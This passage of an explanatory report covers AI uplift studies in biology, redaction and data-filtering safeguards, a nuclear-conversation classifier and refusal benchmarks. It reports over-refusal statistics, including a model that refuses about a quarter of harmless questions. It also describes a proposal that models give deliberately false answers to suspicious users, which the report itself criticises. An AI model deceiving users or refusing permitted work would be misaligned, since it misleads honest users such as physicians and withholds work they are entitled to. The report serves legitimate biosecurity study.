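| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
| One coding task | 0.167 | 0.778 | Not tested |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | Not tested |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

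Long-Form Virology, the only test on which models didn't help, is the most relevant to reading sources. The team gave every participant the key published paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to interpret the right source rather than find it, which left the models with less to add. If so, much of the gain on the other tests came from finding information. But the models may also have helped less because they didn't receive the paper and had to find literature themselves, they refused some requests, and the team accidentally left out part of the instructions. A single paper also gives a reader no conflicting sources to reconcile.

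In the written answers, however, automatic annotators judged that the share in which a major error was corrected rose by 37 percentage points with access to models, though the margin runs from 6 to 67 points. They found no significant change in how often people did independent research. This suggests the models helped more by catching mistakes than by supplying facts.

The novices judged the models' answers poorly. About 83% tried to verify the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. Yet those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and the best model alone often beat the novices who used models. On a molecular biology test, for example, it scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for the novices. A novice who tries to choose between two models' answers may therefore make the result worse.

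### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A model's good answers to technical questions don't guarantee that its user will do good lab work. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such knowledge to get results in the lab.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that together modelled a longer laboratory project. Of the participants, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The team stated only the goal of each task, so participants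 had to find a method themselves and choose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Completed the first core task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the first core task, among those who attended regularly | 62.5% | 79.7% |

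Only the last difference was statistically significant. In a later statistical analysis of all the tasks, access to language models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with language models also had higher completion at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the low success rates it recorded. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a separate survey in which 77 specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time. The result is stronger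 evidence against a very large effect than evidence that there was no effect.

Hong and colleagues' results also complicate the debate about tacit knowledge. They had expected the first core task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model, so some of the skill that people learn from a mentor may be learnable from a video. This gives Brent and McKelvey some support. The models often gave wrong answers on a different task, which required analysing data and choosing the right supplies, so part of the difficulty there was getting correct information. Participants with models made their first requests sooner on that task but asked for the correct items about as often as those without.

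Someone starting from nothing would have had more to do, because the laboratory was already equipped and the team had simplified some tasks and separated them from one another.

### Why the two studies differ

The conflict between the two studies is only apparent, as it was with the resin. One shows a gain of about 3.4 times and the other a gain of 1.4 times, though the true gain in the latter could be zero. But participants in one study solved problems on a computer, while those in the other had to produce physical samples. One headline number is also a ratio of odds, and the other is a ratio of success rates.

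*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier studies, most of which involved fewer people. Neither a 2024 exercise with 15 teams nor a trial with 30 experts the same year found significant uplift. Two laboratory pilots in 2025 had eight and ten participants. One showed no evidence of uplift, and the other showed a trend in favour of the group with AI that was too weak to be conclusive. A 2025 planning trial reported gains of 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4. Planning trials have therefore shown more uplift as models improved. Laboratory trials haven't yet shown much, though the largest ended in August 2025.

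Both of the 2026 studies tested only novices, so neither can test whether people with more training gain more from models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that people with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues give a similar explanation for why models seem to help trained researchers.

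### Expert testing of the newest models

Developers now also test what their models add for specialists, and publish the results in system cards, documents released with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2.

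That uncertainty has grown. In June 2026, Anthropic said the judgement on Mythos 5 was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had several of the same disqualifying weaknesses.

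Those weaknesses matter here because they concern judgement more than knowledge. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model, reports that the model tends to over-engineer and cannot tell workable approaches from unworkable ones as well as an expert can. In a trial on planning, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both much improved by the model and credible in practice. The model still helped with narrower work. In a virology trial described in *Section 2*, another summary of the card, participants who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical mistakes, while those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6.

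The newest results are for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's card at length. Teams of specialists used the model to write reports on two scenarios.

- **Time saved:** graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 and 14 of 16 participants thought that they couldn't have finished within the 16 hours allowed without it.
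- **Feasibility:** no report scored above 3 out of 10.
- **Judgement:** the model cited papers with only a shallow bearing on the problem and overestimated how novel small variations were.

Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at literature review but poor at judging which technical details mattered. Models had a similar weakness on the biomedical questions described earlier. The time savings are estimates, because nobody did the same work without the model.

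Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card agreed that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objected that the finding relied on subjective grading by perhaps fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic hadn't asked a third party to check it. Mowshowitz similarly complains that, for Mythos 5.2, readers don't know what result would have crossed the threshold.

Other developers report less detail or ask a different question. In August 2026, OpenAI treated its updated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. Reflection, the developer of Beam, compared its model with Kimi K3 instead of with the internet, to find out what Beam's release would add to the models already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as small and its results as not statistically significant. Participants wrote plans, which graders checked for 14 elements,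 but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory.

### Recall or reconciliation

No published test isolates the effect of reconciling sources on risk. Most tests measure something close to it, or include it among other skills.

| Test | What it asks for | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-answer knowledge tests | Picking the correct statements on a specialist topic | Recall from reasoning, since the model sees no documents |
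| LitQA | Answers to questions about published research | Locating or remembering a result from weighing rival ones |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory instructions | Spotting a fault in one document from comparing several |
| Novices on a computer | Answers from any source, with or without models | Finding sources, judging them and recalling facts |
| Novices in a laboratory | Physical results | All of these, plus manual skill |
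| Specialists with a model | A report that graders consider feasible | Sorting the literature from the specialists' own knowledge |

ProtocolQA is the test that comes closest to measuring whether a model can detect misleading content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses it alongside a newer test, TroubleshootingBench, whose instructions aren't available online, so a model can't have memorized them. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a task in which the model builds software tools from published papers, which probably requires it to fill gaps in the papers as well as read them. On three of four knowledge tests, GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every model SecureBio had tested before, but such scores can't show whether it weighs sources well. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) puts the synthesis of information in the same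 category as knowledge of laboratory procedures, and acknowledges that its tests don't cover every capability that could matter.

Hong and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Ho and Berg to argue that knowledge tests miss hands-on skill. These tests also don't measure whether a model can reconcile contradictory sources, because the experts who write the questions have already removed the contradictions to leave one correct answer. A model could score very well on them and still rely on the copied 150 °C figure.

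The gap exists partly for legal reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that studies of AI help with weapons could break national security laws or international treaties, and that relevant data are often classified. Researchers therefore use harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

For reconciling sources, the resin would do. A study could give people a set of documents that either agree or conflict, and either provide a model or not. The percentages below are invented:

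| | Documents agree | Documents conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers without a model | 60% | 30% |
| Right answers with a model | 80% | 65% |
| Uplift | 20 points | 35 points |

The model helps in both cases, but by 15 points more when the documents conflict, and those 15 points are the part of the uplift that comes from handling conflict. With 400 people split evenly among the four groups and one question each, the margin of error on the 15 points would be about 18 points either way, so the study could easily miss the effect. Asking each person many questions would shrink that margin. A harmless test also can't establish that the literature in a dangerous field is as hard to sort as the invented literature.

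### Help for both sides

A model that falls for false documents is less useful both to attackers and to people who do protective work. Better reconciliation helps a physician who finds case reports that disagree about how to treat a poisoned patient, and a researcher who has to decide which of several measurements apply when setting safety limits for a laboratory. It also helps an inspector who compares a company's declarations with its delivery records, since someone may have forged them, much like the false trade review that an agent met in *DRNoise*.

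OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 shows how closely useful and dangerous abilities are tied. OpenAI trained it for work in the life sciences, where it outperformed the regular GPT-5.5 on useful tasks, and rated its biological capability "High", short of the top level, "Critical". Developers control access to try to separate honest users from those who might do harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model, offered to the public with strong biology safeguards and to vetted organizations with fuller access. Safeguards also stop honest users, and *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms.

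Improvements in this ability may help some users more than others, because some need many right answers in a row. Suppose a model chooses correctly between conflicting sources 80% of the time. A physician with one question has an 80% chance of a right answer, but someone whose project depends on ten such choices, with no way to check any of them, has only an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If the model improves to 95%, the physician's chance rises by about a fifth, while the chance of getting all ten right rises more than fivefold, to 60%.

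On these assumptions, unreliability hinders long projects far more than single questions, and that hindrance disappears quickly as models improve. The low feasibility scores for plans written with Mythos 5.2 would fit this account, although the graders may have had other reasons. The calculation also applies to legitimate work such as developing a vaccine, which takes many correct choices in a row. But legitimate teams can usually check each choice with colleagues or an experiment, so they depend less than attackers on the model getting everything right the first time.

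Zhang and colleagues suggest deliberately giving unreliable answers. They argue that a refusal prompts a determined user to look elsewhere, while a plausible but wrong answer wastes the user's effort, so it may be a stronger deterrent. But this would require knowing who is asking, because a physician who received the same wrong answer would have no more reason to doubt it than an attacker would, and would act on it sooner.

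## Whether withholding information still protects it

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving false answers to suspicious users, which would be an unusual safeguard. Most existing safeguards leave something out, on the assumption that the reader can't supply the missing part or that most people lack the time and expertise to do so.

| Protection | Who uses it | What the reader lacks | What could make up for it |
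|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Governments | Whole documents | Public facts that point to the same conclusion |
| Redaction | Officials and companies | Passages in a released document | The text around the gap |
| Leaving out details | Authors and publishers | A value or a step | Another paper that includes it |
| Filtering training data | AI developers | A model's memory of a subject | Documents supplied when someone uses the model |

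A model that reads quickly and combines what it finds reduces the time and expertise its user needs. How much protection withholding information still provides then depends mainly on what else is public.

### Harmless facts that add up

Officials often decide document by document what to classify, but some facts become sensitive only in combination. The 2009 US executive order on classified information allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they revealed a sensitive connection that no single item did, a practice known as classification by compilation.

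Suppose the resin factory wants to hide its plan for a second production line. A planning notice mentions a new oven, a job advertisement lists night jobs starting in April, and a supplier's newsletter reports a doubled order. Each is harmless on its own, but anyone who reads all three can guess the plan. *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a 2026 paper on what public records reveal about people and organizations, traces the practical evidence for this effect to a 1951 case in which public sources alone were enough to reproduce most of a classified order of battle (a list of military units and how they are organized).

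The odds calculation used earlier for weighing sources shows why such a leak is easy to miss. Suppose a reader gives the true value of a secret a 10% chance, and each released fact is twice as likely if that value is true as if it is false. One fact raises the chance to 18%, which an official might accept. Five independent facts raise it to 78%, but an official who judged each fact separately against the original 10% would approve all five.

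Reviewers can hardly check every combination of documents by hand, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of documents. Readers trying to piece together withheld information used to face the same obstacle, and models reduce the work for both. An agency could therefore have a model search a planned release for revealing combinations. But models often miss connections between distant passages, so a search that finds nothing would not prove that the release is safe.

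### Five harmless tasks

A model can also combine facts during training. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from hints scattered through its training data if a developer had deleted every statement of that fact. They tested this with harmless facts by giving OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 further training.

In one task, the training examples gave only distances and directions between known cities and places with meaningless labels, such as "City 50337". The distance from one known city puts a place on a circle around that city, and distances from three cities usually narrow it to a single point. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the labeled places, and the researchers added small errors to the distances.

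After about 5,000 examples for each place, GPT-3.5 named the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time. It also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries, although the examples never mentioned food. It did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the models could infer |
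|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of coins with invented names | A slight lean toward the right bias, but with low accuracy |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of hidden formulas | The formula itself in most simple cases, but less often in complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unnamed formulas, mixed together | Which two formulas, better than chance but still poorly |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The hidden values, with an average probability of 80% on the right one |

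The ability was unreliable. Models that had learned two formulas separately were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one after the other. Learning each fact also took many examples made for the purpose, while real hints are few and buried in unrelated text. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to do this in cases that matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so the ability may grow with scale.

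GPT-3.5 did worse when the examples were in its prompt than when it had trained on them. That comparison is out of date, because the researchers gave it at most 200 examples and didn't let it reason in writing. In the puzzle about 12 laboratories, newer models usually found the answer from constraints stated in the prompt. For current models, combining documents at the time of use is probably a greater concern than combining them through training.

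### Later work on unstated patterns

Later studies found that models also pick up unstated patterns in their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) cites models that were trained to choose risky options and could then describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another study, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave more generally as if it lived in that century.

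*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models absorbed more from sources that other training data had shown to be reliable than from unreliable ones, a result closer to the problem of conflicting sources.

Researchers built the training data for these experiments around the pattern. The experiments show that deleting explicit statements of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn it, but they don't show how often a model recovers a fact removed from ordinary text.

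### What a redacted text still reveals

Redaction is easier to test because the original shows what the reader should no longer be able to infer. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) uses 514 texts: student essays, emails from the energy company Enron, and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. It lists 8,053 facts that the texts state or imply. For example, a text about attending a meeting at a company might imply that the writer works there.

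They also wrote 187 security policies, such as one that protects instructors' names, and marked which facts each policy covers. A model received a text and its policy and produced a redacted version. GPT-4.1 mini then judged which facts a reader could still infer, and this gave two scores:

- **Security:** the share of sensitive facts that a reader can no longer infer.
- **Utility:** the share of harmless facts that a reader can still infer.

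Masking removes words or phrases that match the policy. Rewriting has the model rephrase the whole text, and a second pass rephrases the result. The table gives security first and utility second, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | Masking | Rewriting | Rewriting, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% / 80% | 72% / 49% | 77% / 46% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42% / 76% | 63% / 57% | 81% / 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% / 82% | 68% / 55% | 77% / 44% |
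| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% / 78% | 60% / 69% | 69% / 56% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52% / 73% | 64% / 59% | 76% / 44% |

After masking, the method closest to using a black marker, a reader could still infer about half or more of the sensitive facts. The most secure result still exposed about a fifth of them and destroyed 62% of the harmless ones. Even that score may overstate the protection, because a single leaked fact can be enough to defeat it. If a document contains five sensitive facts and each independently has an 81% chance of removal, the chance of removing all five is only about 35%.

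Redaction leaves honest readers with fewer facts, and sometimes false ones. When GPT-4.1 did the rewriting, 3.36% of the statements in its redacted texts had no support in the original, for example because an invented name had replaced a real one. A historian or journalist who relied on the released version could mistake an error introduced by redaction for evidence.

Redaction was also less secure when GPT-4.1 nano received each text in short chunks and couldn't see what came later. Its security score fell from 64.1% to 55.2%. The model couldn't account for later passages that would make earlier ones sensitive, which is also the difficulty with compilation.

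These models date from 2025, and newer ones may redact better. Newer models may also infer more than GPT-4.1 mini does when reading a redacted file, so the scores don't show how much the strongest current model could recover. Each text was also judged without the other documents a real reader might have. Jeon and colleagues warn against fully automatic redaction in fields such as health care, law and finance.

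### Details left out of papers

Authors sometimes omit details because a reviewer considers them dangerous. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience recalled that reviewers of a report on weaknesses in DNA order screening had widely varying opinions, depending on their tolerance for risk. Because authors tend to remove material until every reviewer is satisfied, the most cautious reviewer has the most influence. Diggans called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard.

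Withholding information prevents honest researchers from checking or building on the work. Many ordinary papers already lack details needed to repeat the work, so readers can't easily tell a deliberate gap from a careless one. A short note saying that the authors withheld something, and whom to ask for it, would at least keep colleagues from searching for an error that isn't there.

Leaving out a detail also protects it only while every other source leaves it out. In the resin case, the patent gave no best temperature but the data sheet did. If 20 laboratories know a detail and each independently has a 95% chance of leaving it out, the chance that none publishes it is only 36%. A publisher's decision to withhold a detail matters most when few groups know it, and much less once it has appeared elsewhere.

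### How much is already open

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive biology is already public. They started with 52,713 preprints posted on bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. A keyword filter based on US and international control lists kept 2,361. GPT-4.1 then scored the titles and abstracts of the newest 1,000 three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. An average of 3 or more on any criterion counted as a flag.

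| Type of concern | Papers flagged, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Research that someone could directly misuse | 114 |
| Pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | 142 |
| The team's own governance criteria | 53 |
| At least one of the above | 232 |

The 23.2% applies only to papers that had already passed the keyword filter. If the newest 1,000 are typical of the 2,361, about 550 papers would be flagged, or roughly 1% of all the preprints. This estimate excludes any sensitive papers that the keywords missed.

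The scores are rough. GPT-4.1's three runs agreed well enough for exploratory work on eight of the 17 criteria, but they did not meet the usual standard for reliable conclusions on any criterion. The papers' average score was 1.162 with GPT-4.1 and 0.19 with the open model gpt-oss-120b, so the number of flags probably depends heavily on the judge. No large group of experts checked the results.

The screening may have missed some papers because abstracts rarely contain the detailed methods, where the most sensitive material would usually be. It may also have flagged some papers unnecessarily, since an abstract can mention a dangerous subject without helping anyone misuse it. Sharma and colleagues state that their flags don't measure anyone's ability to cause harm. The flags also don't show whether the details that authors left out would still be hard to find.

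They propose that authors declare sensitive content in a form when posting a preprint, and that journals publish abstracts openly but limit detailed methods to researchers who prove their identity. This hinders honest readers less than deleting the methods, because a colleague can still obtain them.

### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can remove a subject from a model's training data instead of from the public record. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) from scratch, leaving out documents on biology that someone could misuse. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtering's effect survived far more retraining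 than earlier safeguards had.

The filter affects only what a model learns in training, though. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as an unfiltered one. The protection is therefore weakest when a model reads documents that someone has fetched, which is the situation that matters most for reconciling sources.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person could use the search tool directly. That is reasonable when one document contains the answer, as in their test, but less convincing when the documents contradict one another, since reconciling them takes expertise. They didn't test whether a filtered model could still reconcile such documents.

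They also tried to teach models false information about the subject, but found no compelling evidence that this improved on filtering. In some cases, it made the filtered models better at answering the questions. They used the false information in training, not in answers to users, so their results don't settle whether giving users deliberately wrong answers, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would work.

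The drawbacks of filtering are clearer in specialized models. EvolutionaryScale, which builds models of proteins, left millions of viral sequences out of the training data for ESM-3. At the National Academies workshop, the company's Nick Sofroniew acknowledged that this made the model worse at some tasks involving viruses and less useful to researchers who develop vaccines and other treatments.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, measured the same trade-off across models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They correlated the models' predicted mutation effects with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement.

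| Gain in correlation from the smallest to the largest model | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Viral proteins left out | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filter was selective, and its effect grew with the size of the model. But further training on the missing sequences, which are public, restored almost all the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time. The filter therefore offers little protection unless access to either the model or the data is limited.

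### Controlling access to data

In February 2026, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities proposed limiting access to a narrow band of infectious disease data, much as hospitals and researchers now do with sensitive health records. Their framework, described in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, covers data that would make misuse materially easier, such as data linking a virus's genes to how it behaves, and leaves most biological data open. More than 100 researchers endorsed it.

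The proposal is aimed mainly at models trained on biological data, and less at chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, who co-wrote it, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where no one can track who downloads it. Developers who now leave out viral data have to guess which data matter, because they have no expert guidance. Under the framework, governments would also reassess the restrictions regularly.

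The protein experiments give the proposal some support. Filtering mostly weakened models on the virus families it removed and had little general effect on other viruses, so controls on a few families might work without damaging the rest of the field. That support isn't fully independent, because Maiwald and Oliver Crook co-wrote both the protein study and the paper that sets out the proposal.

Nobody can recall data that people have already downloaded, so controls would be most useful for data that laboratories have not yet published. Honest researchers would have to apply for access and face delays. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that small research groups can't afford to build managed-access systems and that government funders would have to help. Another participant, Vinson, suggested that scientists with fewer resources should have a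 say in the rules. Otherwise, controls could favour large institutions that already have staff to handle applications.

### Recognizing dangerous conversations

A developer that hosts its own model can also check each conversation as it happens. In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, for conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it with national laboratories and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons.

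Such a filter is hard to build because the people who know the secrets don't run the model. The NNSA spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. It then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so the agency could share it with the company's staff. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on invented prompts, partly to avoid using customers' conversations. The NNSA confirmed that the labels were right.

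The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. Since the classifier labeled 96.2% of them correctly overall, about three-quarters must have been harmful, which leaves only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

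As with contradictions, when harmful conversations are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, fewer than one flag in ten would be right.

Anthropic found that its classifier raised false alarms in real use when news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons. A further step, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. Anthropic described the classifier as a way to monitor a share of conversations, so a false flag leads to extra scrutiny of a private discussion but not necessarily a refusal. Anthropic didn't report how well the classifier handles answers that become sensitive only when a model combines public facts.

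### Refusing too little or too much

A system that refuses requests can fail in two ways, by answering dangerous questions or by refusing harmless ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, measure both. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions in three sets:

- 249 that models should refuse for almost everyone;
- 149 on research that someone could misuse, which models should answer only for verified scientists;
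- 144 that models should always answer.

The team asked 52 models from ten developers each question ten times. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the dangerous requests. Most answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but the strictest answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of dangerous requests, also refused 23.7% of the harmless ones, or about 34 of 144.

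That figure overstates how much wrong refusals would affect ordinary biologists. Ten of the 24 themes in the harmless set are deliberately close to the line between safe and dangerous subjects, and the wrong refusals clustered in those themes. Wrong refusals probably most affect people who work near that line, such as virologists and biosafety officers.

The strictest models did refuse more harmless questions, but greater caution doesn't always have that cost. The team tested four models in May 2026 and again on 2 July:

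| Model | Dangerous requests refused, May | Dangerous requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

All four models' scores on harmless questions stayed within about two points, so Gemini became much stricter with almost no loss in performance on this test. The changes also mean a published refusal score describes a model's behavior on a particular date. An official who relies on one should ask when the test took place and whether the developer has since changed its filters.

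One developer's caution protects less if others are permissive. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models lead freely downloadable ones by about four months, and none of the downloadable models refused even half of the dangerous requests. Marshall and colleagues therefore want developers to agree on a minimum standard, though they warn that common rules could leave all developers with the same gaps. In their test, nearly all models answered most questions on one of the dangerous themes.

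BioTIER measures a model's policy, not how much the model would help, because it doesn't assess whether answers are correct. A model that confidently passes on a false claim gets the same score as one that sorts out the conflicting evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam's refusal rate as 64.6%, second among 13 models, and cautions that a high rate doesn't show how much refusals hinder people with legitimate requests.

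Letting verified scientists ask more would reduce that burden, but institutions would have to prevent people from sharing accounts, and checking someone's identity doesn't establish their intent. Marshall and colleagues plan to study what information the wrong refusals withhold and how much that hinders researchers. Until somebody measures this, officials can compare how strict safeguards are more easily than they can judge whether the strictness is worth the burden on researchers.
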